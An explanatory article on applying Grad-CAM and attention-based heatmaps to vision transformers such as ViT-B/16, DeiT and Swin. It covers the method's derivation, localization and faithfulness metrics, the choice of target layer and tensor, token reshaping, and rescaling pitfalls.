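# Grad-CAM and attention-based heatmaps for vision transformers

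## Vision transformers, Grad-CAM and the two ways a heatmap is judged

In image classification, a heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks which regions of an image contributed to a neural network's output. Engineers use heatmaps to find out why a network mislabelled a photograph, or to locate an object when there are no labelled boxes to train a detector on. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for producing them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and store intermediate results as grids with the same layout as the image. Vision transformers (ViTs) instead cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, which exchange information through self-attention. Applying Grad-CAM to ViTs requires choices that the original method did not, and several rival methods start from self-attention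 instead.

### From pixels to a class score in ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a model from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible, using image patches in place of words. Its "Base" model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, has about 86 million parameters and is a common test model for heatmap methods.

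The model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch holds 768 numbers, and a trained linear projection maps them to a vector of length 768, the patch token. The model then puts an extra token, called the class token or [CLS], at the front of the sequence. Its starting value is learned and is the same for every image. Finally, the model adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else in the sequence marks where a patch came from.

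The tokens pass through twelve blocks of identical design. With $\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, each block computes

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell .$$

LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The two additions are residual connections, which add each step's output to its input. After the last block, the model normalizes the class token, and a linear head turns its 768 numbers into one score per class. The head takes no patch token as input, so patches can affect the score only through what the class token has drawn from them by attention.

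Self-attention works with three shorter vectors, which the layer computes from each token with trained matrices. The query represents what a token is looking to match, the key represents what other tokens can match it on, and the value is the content it passes along. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one. The token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes this for a whole sequence at once as

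$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax term is a table with 197 rows and 197 columns, and its entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$. That table is an attention map. ViT-B/16 runs twelve such operations, called heads, side by side in every block, each with keys of length 64, then joins their outputs and projects them back to length 768. A single image therefore produces 144 attention maps.

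Any patch can attend to any other from the first block onwards, and trained models do so. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance across the image over which each head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image while others attended mostly to nearby patches, and the average distance increased with depth.

### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

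Grad-CAM starts from one layer of the network, the target layer. In a convolutional network the output of that layer is a stack of grids called channels or feature maps, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ before the final softmax. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score would change if that one activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions of a channel to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels with those weights, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function):

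$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The result is a coarse map at the resolution of the target layer, 14 by 14 for the last convolutional layer of VGG, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because they are interested in features that raise the score, and they reason that locations with negative values probably belong to other categories. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and localized it less well. They chose the last convolutional layer because deeper layers capture higher-level content, while the fully connected layers that follow discard position. Besides a class score, $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, including a word of a caption or the answer to a question about the image.

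The formula is easiest to defend for the networks that an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), was limited to. These networks average each final feature map over all positions and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier with weights $w^c_k$. The class score is then $\sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, so the gradient with respect to every activation in channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$. Grad-CAM's channel weight therefore equals the classifier's own weight up to a constant factor, and the two maps coincide. Before the ReLU, such a map is an exact breakdown of the score by location. In any other architecture, the weight is an approximation around the current activations, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of the layers above the target layer.

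Grad-CAM relies on two assumptions about the network, which Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. The target layer has height and width dimensions that correspond to the image, and each channel encodes a meaningful visual pattern, so that a single weight can apply to the whole grid. Grad-CAM also uses a channel's average gradient to measure its contribution, which can fail even on convolutional networks. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept only the part of an image that a given channel highlighted and recorded how far the class score rose above that of a blank baseline. Among three channels with weights 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, the one with the largest weight produced the smallest rise. This single example shows that the ranking can be wrong, but not how often.

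### What a transformer does not provide

A ViT block outputs a matrix of 197 tokens by 768 numbers, with no image rows or columns. One token, the class token, corresponds to no place in the image. The other 196 are easy to fold back into a 14 by 14 grid because the order of the patches is known, but it is harder to say what the grid contains. Every layer of a convolutional network is local by construction, whereas in a ViT only the MLP layers are. After several rounds of attention, the token at the position of a dog's ear may hold information about the sofa behind it. Wall and colleagues argue that deeper layers often lose the strictly localized structure that convolutional feature maps keep. However, residual connections add a token's earlier content back in at every block, so a late patch token can still carry a good deal of information about its own patch.

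The assumption about channels is also doubtful. A token's 768 coordinates are not the outputs of filters passed over an image, and the architecture does not tie a coordinate to one visual pattern. There is also no obvious tensor to use as $A$, since Wall and colleagues list six candidates within each block. A Grad-CAM map on a transformer may still be right, but it needs testing because the derivation that supports it on a CAM-style network no longer applies.

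### Localization and faithfulness

Localization is how well a heatmap overlaps the object people have marked. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. When a model relies on something other than the object, a faithful heatmap localizes poorly.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "car" largely because of the road. A faithful heatmap would highlight the road and fail a localization test based on an annotator's box around the car. A heatmap that covered the car would pass but misrepresent the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues found a real case in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training pictures, taken from an image search, turned out to show men in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. Maps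 centred on uniforms or instruments would have hidden this bias. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

Good localization can also be uninformative even when the model relies on nothing improper. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit outlines it perfectly but doesn't show why the network chose 3 over 8 or 9, because part of the evidence is the blank space on the left where those digits would have a stroke. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose definitions *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adopts, made a similar distinction in language processing between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and complained that authors often conflate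 the two.

### Measures of localization

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a class's heatmap lies on an annotated object of that class. The score is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses. Selvaraju and colleagues added a variant that also counts a hit when the heatmap for a class absent from the image stays below a threshold.

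The Pointing Game checks only a heatmap's peak, so a poor map can score well when the object is large. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) calculated the chance level on 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a dataset with pixel-level object masks. The bounding boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a randomly placed peak scores about 0.6.

The Energy-Based Pointing Game, which Wang and colleagues introduced with Score-CAM, uses the whole map. *SS-CAM* (2020) gives it as the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the annotated region:

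$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{region}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L^c_{ij}} .$$

The original version uses a bounding box as the region. Nishankar and colleagues used the object's exact outline instead, which lowered the score of a random map to 0.18, the average share of the image that the objects fill. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Mean intersection over union (mean IoU) is the standard measure in image segmentation. The tester applies a threshold to turn the heatmap into a yes-or-no mask, then divides the area shared by the mask and the annotation by the total area they cover together. A mask that covers the whole object and an equal area of background has an IoU of 0.5. The mean is taken over classes, which are object and background in a test that separates only those two. The result depends on the threshold as well as the heatmap.

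### Measures of faithfulness and stability

Most tests of faithfulness alter the image and measure how the model's score changes. Petsiuk and colleagues defined two such tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. With a good map the probability drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an emptied image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

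The result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Pixels restored to a plain canvas can form misleading shapes, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval region a balloon. They therefore restored pixels to a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

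The two tests can also rank heatmaps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out heatmaps do better on insertion because they bring in more secondary evidence, while sharper ones do better on deletion. It argues that deletion is preferable because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

Perturbation tests on transformers usually work patch by patch. The scheme goes back to Samek and colleagues, who replaced 9 by 9 pixel regions with random values, most important region first, and averaged the loss of score over $L$ steps and over all images:

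$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(\mathbf{x}^{(0)}) - f(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}) \Big\rangle .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $f$ is the class score. A larger value means a steeper fall and a better ranking. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, so their figure covers only the top of the ranking. Removing the least important patches first tests the bottom, since the score should hold up while unimportant patches are being removed. A wide gap between the two curves indicates a good ranking. A ViT accepts sequences of any length, so a tester can also drop patch tokens instead of inventing replacement pixels.

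All of these tests use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the regions. Faithfulness Correlation, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines, takes the sizes of the values into account too. It draws random sets $S$ of pixels, all of the same size, and resets each set in turn to a baseline value such as black. The score is the correlation, over these draws, between the drop in the model's output and the sum of the heatmap values in the set. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), with $\phi_j$ for the heatmap value of pixel $j$, $s$ for the model's score and $x^{\setminus S}$ for the altered image,

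$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big).$$

A value of 1 means that the heatmap predicts the drops up to scale. There are too many subsets to test them all, so the estimate varies with the number of draws. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 draws per image to limit the computation in a large comparison, and found this the noisiest of their measures.

Max-Sensitivity concerns stability. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines it as the largest change in the heatmap that any small change of the input, within a radius $r$, can produce:

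$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\| .$$

In practice, testers estimate sensitivity from a few random perturbations, and lower is better. A heatmap that is the same for every picture scores zero, so a low score is useful only alongside evidence of faithfulness. Some sensitivity may even be appropriate, because when small changes to the picture sharply change the model's output, a faithful heatmap may have to change too.

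## Applying Grad-CAM to patch tokens, step by step

The Python library pytorch-grad-cam includes a method for running Grad-CAM on ViTs that several other toolkits have adopted. It treats the patch tokens as the output of a convolutional layer, with each token's 768 coordinates as the channels and the patch's position in the image as the row and column. The Grad-CAM formula does not change, but the user has to supply a suitable target layer and a function that reshapes the tokens into a grid, both of which a convolutional network provides by itself.

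### The recipe for ViT-B/16

The library's PyPI page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists the first layer normalization of the last block as the common target layer for a ViT. In ViT-B/16, this layer outputs $\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{11})$, which feeds the self-attention of block 12. The library attaches a hook to the layer, a small function that copies the layer's output during the forward pass and the gradient of the score with respect to that output during the backward pass.

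The user also chooses which output to explain. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite imagery whose Grad-CAM code follows the library's, takes the highest-scoring class if the user names none. On a misclassified photograph the default heatmap therefore belongs to the wrong label. The usual target is the raw class score, and pytorch-grad-cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* gives the reason: softmax makes the classes compete, so a gradient taken after it also reflects evidence against the other classes. With $F$ for the hooked activations and $p_c$ for the softmax probability of class $c$,

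$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial F} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial y^j}{\partial F}\Big).$$

The bracket shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of class $c$, so the gradients are smallest for the most confident predictions.

With the activations and gradients stored, each a matrix of 197 rows and 768 columns, the code does the following:

1. It removes the class token's row from both matrices, which leaves 196 rows.
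2. It reshapes each matrix into a 14 by 14 grid with 768 channels. The tokens follow reading order, so patch 30 goes to the third row, second column.
3. It averages each channel's gradient over the 196 positions to get 768 weights.
4. It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the channels and sets negative sums to zero.
5. It rescales the 14 by 14 result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels.

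If $F_{ik}$ is channel $k$ of token $i$, with $i=0$ for the class token, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad L^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha^c_k F_{ik}\Big).$$

The reshape doesn't change any of these numbers. One could compute $L^c_i$ for the flat sequence and reshape it into a grid at the end, as Wall and colleagues describe. The reshape does assume that token $i$ still represents patch $i$ after eleven blocks of attention. Each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the smooth contours in a published overlay come only from interpolation between cells when the map is enlarged.

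After layer normalization, a patch can also be bright because of channels with negative weights. The feature maps that Grad-CAM takes from a network such as VGG come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so only channels with positive weights can make a location bright. Normalized tokens have negative activations too, and a negative activation times a negative weight raises the score. For example, with weights (0.5, −0.25), a patch with activations (0, −2) scores 0.5 even though its positively weighted channel is zero.

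### Why the output of the last block gives a blank map

In a ViT that classifies from the class token, Grad-CAM fails for every image when applied to the output of the last transformer block, the apparent equivalent of the last convolutional layer that Selvaraju and colleagues used. The classification head takes only the final class token as input, so $\partial y^c/\partial \mathbf{z}_{12}^i = 0$ for every patch, where $\mathbf{z}_{12}^i$ is token $i$ after block 12. The patch gradients are also zero earlier in the block, at the MLP's output, at the second layer normalization and at the output of the attention step. After that step, the block processes each token separately, so no change to a patch token can reach the class token.

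The patch tokens' gradients become nonzero at the input of the last attention step. In each head, the class token receives an attention-weighted sum of all the values. A patch affects this sum through its value and through its key, which helps set its weight. (Its query only affects its own output, which the model discards.) The model computes all three vectors from the output of the layer normalization that the recipe hooks, so this is the last place in the network where the full patch tokens still influence the score.

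The zeros are exact for any image and any training, so all 768 weights are zero and the map is blank. For this reason, MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, the manual of an image-classification toolkit that calls pytorch-grad-cam, warns against using the last block's output. pytorch-grad-cam's recipe for a larger ViT uses the output of the second-to-last block, which also lies before the final attention step. Wall and colleagues drew maps for a ViT-B/16 at every layer and found that some of the final-layer maps were nearly blank, which they explain in the same way.

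The mistake can be hard to spot in a published description. In *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network*, Shahi and Bagale (2025) trained seven networks, including a ViT-B/16, to recognize pneumonia and compared their Grad-CAM maps. For the ViT, they describe hooking the final linear layer of the last block's MLP and averaging the gradients over the patch tokens. If the classifier takes only the class token, those gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank. But they report that, for bacterial pneumonia, 60.5% of the activation in the strongest fifth of the ViT's heatmap fell inside a rough outline of the lungs, so the map was not blank. They do not specify which tokens feed their custom classification head. Either the head uses patch tokens or the code differs from the printed formula, and a reader cannot interpret the lung maps without knowing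 which.

### Models that average their patch tokens

Some ViTs have no class token and classify from the average of the patch tokens. If such a model normalizes the final tokens, averages them and applies a linear classifier, it has the same design as CAM, with patch tokens in place of image locations. When the target layer is the final normalization, every patch has the same gradient, and the map before the ReLU is an exact breakdown of the score by token, apart from the classifier's constant term and a scale factor. The last layer therefore has the best mathematical support as a target in these models, although it is useless as a target in class-token models.

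The order of averaging and normalization matters a little. If the model averages first, every patch still receives the same gradient, but normalizing the average makes the score nonlinear in the tokens, so the map becomes an approximation. With either order, the map breaks the score down by token. If a token has absorbed information from elsewhere in the image, the heatmap shows that information's contribution at the token's own position.

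### Patch-average weights and class-token weights

Some adaptations for class-token models take the 768 weights from a different row of the gradient matrix. Wall and colleagues describe both versions: the patch average $\alpha^c_k$ above, and the gradient at the class token alone,

$$\hat{\alpha}^c_k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{0k}} .$$

The activations that these weights multiply are the patch tokens' in both versions.

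A lot can depend on this. Suppose an image is cut into a 2 by 2 grid of patches, with two channels per token. The patch gradients average to (0.5, −0.25), and the class token's gradient is (−0.2, 0.6).

| Patch | Activations | Patch-average weights (0.5, −0.25) | Class-token weights (−0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2, 0) | 1 | −0.4, set to 0 |
| Top right | (0, 1) | −0.25, set to 0 | 0.6 |
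| Bottom left | (3, 1) | 1.25 | 0 |
| Bottom right | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The first map highlights the left column and the second highlights the right, even though both use the same model, image, class and layer, and both could be captioned "Grad-CAM".

The patch average is 1/196 of the rate at which the score would change if channel $k$ rose by the same amount in every patch. The class-token gradient is the rate at which the score would change if channel $k$ rose only in the class token. Applying this gradient to patches requires assuming that a channel has the same meaning in both kinds of token. That is plausible to a degree, since all tokens pass through the same trained matrices, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

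The assumption is even weaker at the recipe's usual target layer, the first layer normalization. That layer's output goes only into the attention step, while the residual connection carries the unnormalized token around it. A change to the class token here can therefore affect the result only through the token's query, which determines which patches it draws on, and through its own key and value. A positive gradient in a channel may mean that raising that channel would make the class token attend to more useful patches, which does not imply that patches with high activations in that channel support the class.

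Averaging gradients over patches can give a channel a weight with the wrong sign for some patches, as it can in Grad-CAM on convolutional networks. Suppose a dog fills 10 of 196 patches, and a channel has a gradient of 0.9 on each of those patches and −0.05 on each of the other 186. The sum is 9 − 9.3 = −0.3, so the channel gets a slightly negative weight everywhere, although raising its activation on the dog's patches would raise the score. The package's PyPI page lists a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before summing over channels.

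At the output of the last block, averaging the gradient over the patch tokens gives a blank map, while using the class token's gradient as the weights gives a coloured one. The coloured map shows how well each patch token lines up with the direction in which changing the class token would raise the score. It doesn't show what the score depends on, because overwriting every patch token at that point would leave the prediction unchanged. Code can also produce this map by accident if it averages the gradient over all 197 tokens and removes the class token only afterwards. The 196 patch-token gradients are zero, so the average is the class-token gradient divided by 197, and the final rescaling cancels the divisor.

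### Extra tokens, Swin and other hierarchical designs

Dropping only the first token works for models with one extra token at the front. DeiT, a ViT that learns partly from another network's predictions, adds a distillation token next to the class token. With 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel image, it has 198 tokens, so the user must remove two. Some newer models add register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that correspond to no patch. A model with a class token and four registers would have 201 tokens at the same image and patch size. MMPretrain has a setting for the number of extra tokens, which it normally fills in from the model's own definition.

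If the user removes too few tokens, the reshape usually fails with an error, because 197 values do not fit into a 14 by 14 grid. A function that takes "the 196 tokens after the first" is more dangerous, because the heatmap still looks normal when it is wrong. On DeiT, this function puts the distillation token in the top-left cell and moves every patch one cell to the right, with the end of each row wrapping onto the next.

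The distillation token also complicates the weighting because it has its own classifier head. A user who prefers class-token weights therefore has two candidate rows, and Wall and colleagues note that both may need consideration. The extra token does not make the last block's output usable for Grad-CAM, since the patch tokens there still feed neither head.

Swin is the best-known hierarchical design. It starts from small patches, restricts attention to local windows and merges neighbouring tokens between stages, so the grid gets coarser with depth, as in a convolutional network. For a 224-pixel image, the standard models end with a 7 by 7 grid of 49 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Swin has no class token and classifies from the average of the final tokens, so the last layer is a valid target. MMPretrain uses Swin's final normalization layer. The page on PyPI suggests the first normalization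 of the last block for both Swin and ViT. For Swin, that choice loses the exact breakdown of the class score by token that is available after the last attention step, though it does not produce zeros.

pytorch-grad-cam's recipes for models from the Hugging Face collection show how the target and the reshape vary together:

| Model | Target layer | Tokens to remove | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32, 384-pixel input | Output of the second-to-last block | Class token | 12 by 12 |
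| Swin-L | Final layer normalization | None | Image height and width divided by 32 |
| SegFormer | Layer normalization of the last stage | None | Image height and width divided by 32 |
| CvT | Second-to-last layer of the last stage | Class token | Image height and width divided by 16 |
| MobileViT | Last 1 by 1 convolution | None | Already a grid |

CvT builds convolutions into a transformer but keeps a class token, so the target layer for Grad-CAM moves back one layer, as for ViT. MobileViT mixes convolutional and transformer layers and ends in a convolution, so Grad-CAM applies without reshaping.

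Hierarchical models often accept images of any shape, so the reshape function has to calculate the grid from the image. A 480 by 640 image gives SegFormer a grid of 15 rows and 20 columns, or 300 tokens. If the user swaps the rows and columns, the 300 tokens still fit, and the code returns a scrambled map without raising an error. Implementations of the same model also store tokens differently. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer*, the tokens already have separate height and width axes, so the function only needs to move the channel axis. Hugging Face's *Swin Transformer* describes a version that can return both a flat sequence and a reshaped grid.

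### What rescaling hides

The last step fits every map to the same colour scale. For a single layer, the code in AiTLAS computes

$$\hat{L}_i = \frac{L_i - \min L}{(\max L - \min L) + 10^{-7}},$$

where the small constant prevents a division by zero. This removes the absolute size of the values. The patch-average map in the example, (1, 0, 1.25, 0), becomes (0.8, 0, 1, 0), and so would a map a thousand times weaker. It also removes any level that the patches have in common. Values of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, which mean that the whole image supports the class almost equally, turn into an even spread from 0 to 1 with one patch apparently irrelevant.

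Heatmaps for different classes therefore can't be compared in strength. For example, the pytorch-grad-cam recipes produce heatmaps for both "Egyptian cat" and "remote control" on one photograph. SegFormer's five most probable classes for that photograph are all cats, but the remote-control map is stretched in the same way as the cat map, so its brightest patch would look just as red.

The ReLU sets negative scores to zero before rescaling. With weights (−0.5, −0.25), the four patches in the example score −1, −0.25, −1.75 and −1, so the map is blank even though some patches count against the class much more than others. A zero gradient also produces a blank map, so the cause may be either negative scores for every patch or a badly placed hook. Printing the minimum and maximum scores before the ReLU would tell the two apart.

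The small constant added to the denominator during normalisation, $10^{-7}$, can leave a map nearly blank if its raw values are tiny. A map with raw values from 0 to 0.001 still reaches full colour, but one with values from 0 to $10^{-8}$ peaks at about 0.09. Explaining a very confident prediction through its softmax probability can push gradients towards this range.

Averaging over several layers, which the PyPI page suggests when the user is unsure which layer will work best, makes the problem worse. The AiTLAS code rescales each layer's map to 0–1, averages the maps, and rescales the result again. A layer with tiny gradients therefore counts as much as one with large gradients, unless its map is blank.

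An optional smoothing step can lose the sign in another way. It projects the weighted channels onto their first principal component, the pattern that accounts for the most variation across patches, instead of adding them up. This removes noise, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the calculation can return a pattern or its negative. The AiTLAS code sets negative values to zero after the projection without correcting the sign, so the smoothed map can keep the background and erase the object.

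## How the choice of layer and internal tensor changes the heatmap

The common method takes activations from the first layer normalization of the last block, but the Grad-CAM formula can also use other tensors. Wall and colleagues list six tensors in each transformer block that could stand in for a convolutional feature map, and ViT-B/16 has twelve blocks. The choice determines which step of the computation a heatmap describes and how closely each grid cell corresponds to the image patch underneath it.

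### Six candidate tensors in each block

Tokens enter block $\ell$ as $\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$, become $\mathbf{z}'_\ell$ after the attention step and leave as $\mathbf{z}_\ell$. With $A$ for one head's attention map and $V$ for its values, the six candidates are:

| Tensor | Formula | Size in ViT-B/16 | What a bright patch means | Does token $i$ still match patch $i$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized input tokens | $\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})$ | 197 × 768 | The token has features that raise the score through this block's attention | As far as earlier blocks preserved the match |
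| Attention matrix | $A$ | 197 × 197 per head | The class token draws on this patch in heads that support the class | Yes, each column belongs to one token |
| Head output | $AV$ | 197 × 64 per head | The mixture that the head delivers to this position has features that raise the score | In position only |
| Second normalization | $\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)$ | 197 × 768 | The token, with the attention result added, has features that raise the score through the MLP | Largely, through the residual connection |
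| MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell))$ | 197 × 768 | The MLP's change to the token raises the score | Largely |
| Residual output | $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ | 197 × 768 | The whole token, as it leaves the block, has features that raise the score | Largely, through the residual connections |

The tokens that enter block 12 already contain information about relationships between patches, because they have gone through eleven rounds of attention. Wall and colleagues describe the normalized input tokens as free of these relationships because layer normalization works on one token at a time, but that is true only of the normalization step.

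The head output has the weakest link to positions in the image. Its row $i$ is a weighted sum of the values of all tokens, and no residual connection adds back the token's own content. If the token over a patch of sky puts 90% of its attention on a dog, its row consists mostly of dog features, and the heatmap colours the sky. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured this effect on ViT-B/32 by computing how strongly the centre token depended on each input pixel. In the later blocks, the joined output of the heads depended mainly on the centre patch only after the residual connection had added the token's earlier content. The MLP's output stayed local even before the residual addition, so it is a safer target than the head output.

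The attention matrix has no feature channels, so the usual adaptation keeps the class token's row from each head and treats the twelve heads as channels. The resulting heatmap shows where the class token gets its information but not what the patches contain. The same method fails for the head output, which Wall and colleagues list as an option, because the class token's row there holds 64 numbers with no patch axis to reshape into an image.

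With either of these per-head tensors, the user must also decide whether to sum the heads before or after applying the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If two heads give a patch 0.6 and −0.4, summing first gives 0.2 and applying the ReLU first gives 0.6.

The residual output of one block and the normalized input of the next hold the same tokens, before and after normalization, but they can produce different heatmaps. The residual output also affects the score through the skip connection around the next block's attention, so the gradients and channel weights differ.

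### Class information and location at different depths

Tokens from an early block still resemble their patches but contain little information about the class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, measured this by applying the model's own classifier to patch tokens from every block and checking where the correct class ranked. The average rank improved with depth in all seven models they tested. In the last block of ViT-B/16, 67% of the patch tokens gave the correct class the highest score.

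In the same study, blocking attention between patches in ViT-B/32 cut the share of patch tokens that identified the class from 60.73% to 0.12%. Patch tokens therefore get class information by drawing on other patches, which also brings in information from elsewhere in the image. This makes the trade-off hard to avoid, since a layer whose patch tokens hold much class information has tokens that already mix information from different patches.

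In the last block of ViT-B/32, the class could be identified from 72% of the tokens on the labelled object and 56% of the tokens outside it. Vilas and colleagues offer two explanations. The background tokens may have absorbed information from the object, in which case a heatmap that highlights them puts the evidence in the wrong place. Or the classifier may have learned to associate certain surroundings with the class, in which case highlighting the background correctly reflects the model.

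Late layers look better, with some limits, when judged by how well their tokens preserve location. Raghu and colleagues compared tokens from the final block with the pixels at every position using centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two sets of vectors vary across the same images. Tokens from the interior of the grid were most similar to their own patch, though tokens at the edge also resembled other edge positions. A convolutional ResNet localized less well by the same measure. The team traced the transformer's localization to its residual connections, which carry patch tokens through the second half of the network with relatively little change.

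Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree with Raghu and colleagues that patch tokens in ViT-B/16 keep spatial information in the earlier blocks, but disagree about the last block. In block 5, for example, one MLP channel responded to the gravel in a photograph and not to the lizard standing on it. In the last block, channels responded almost evenly across the image. The researchers also applied the classifier, without retraining it, to one patch token at a time. It classified 75.75% of ImageNet's validation images correctly on average across patch positions and 80.16% at the best position, compared with 84.20% for the normal model. They conclude that the last block works like average pooling and leaves roughly the same information in every token.

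The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a token can contain the class information that all the others contain and still resemble its own patch more than any other. The models also differ, since Raghu and colleagues worked mainly with networks trained on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection than ImageNet. The disagreement hardly matters for Grad-CAM on a class-token model. Gradients at the patch tokens vanish after the last attention step, so the latest usable target is the input to block 12, and both teams found the tokens well localized up to that point.

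The dispute does matter for models that average their patch tokens, because the last layer is the natural target. Raghu and colleagues found much weaker localization in the higher layers of such a model, so an exact breakdown of the score by token is less informative about particular places in the image.

A few patch tokens lose their location information much earlier. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarizes evidence that large ViTs develop outlier tokens, which have exceptionally long vectors, mostly in uniform background areas. An outlier's position and original pixels are hard to recover from its vector, but an image classifier given only an outlier token does better than one given only an ordinary patch token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) followed 1,000 ImageNet images through OpenCLIP, an open version of the image-text model CLIP, and found that the outliers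 appeared after the MLP of layer 6. The class token's attention to single patches also rose sharply from that point.

A heatmap from a later block can therefore show a bright spot on an empty patch of wall. Layer normalization brings all tokens to a similar scale, which keeps an outlier's size from dominating a map built on either normalized tensor, but it can still dominate a map built on the residual output. In both cases, the outlier's content still describes the whole image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that register tokens reduce these artifacts and make feature maps smoother. The right layer may therefore differ between versions of the same model with and without registers.

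### One image, more than a hundred heatmaps

Wall and colleagues drew heatmaps for all of these choices on one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet classified correctly. They made 144 maps from twelve blocks, six tensors and two weightings (the patch-average gradient or the class token's gradient), plus twelve maps of the class token's raw attention, one for each block.

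The maps differed. Some concentrated on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted, with the dog dark and the background bright. Middle layers often gave more plausible results than the last layer. An author who wants a heatmap centred on the dog could choose from many of these maps. Wall and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration, not a benchmark. It covers one image and one model, and they judged the maps by eye, so it does not show that the maps centred on the dog are the faithful ones.

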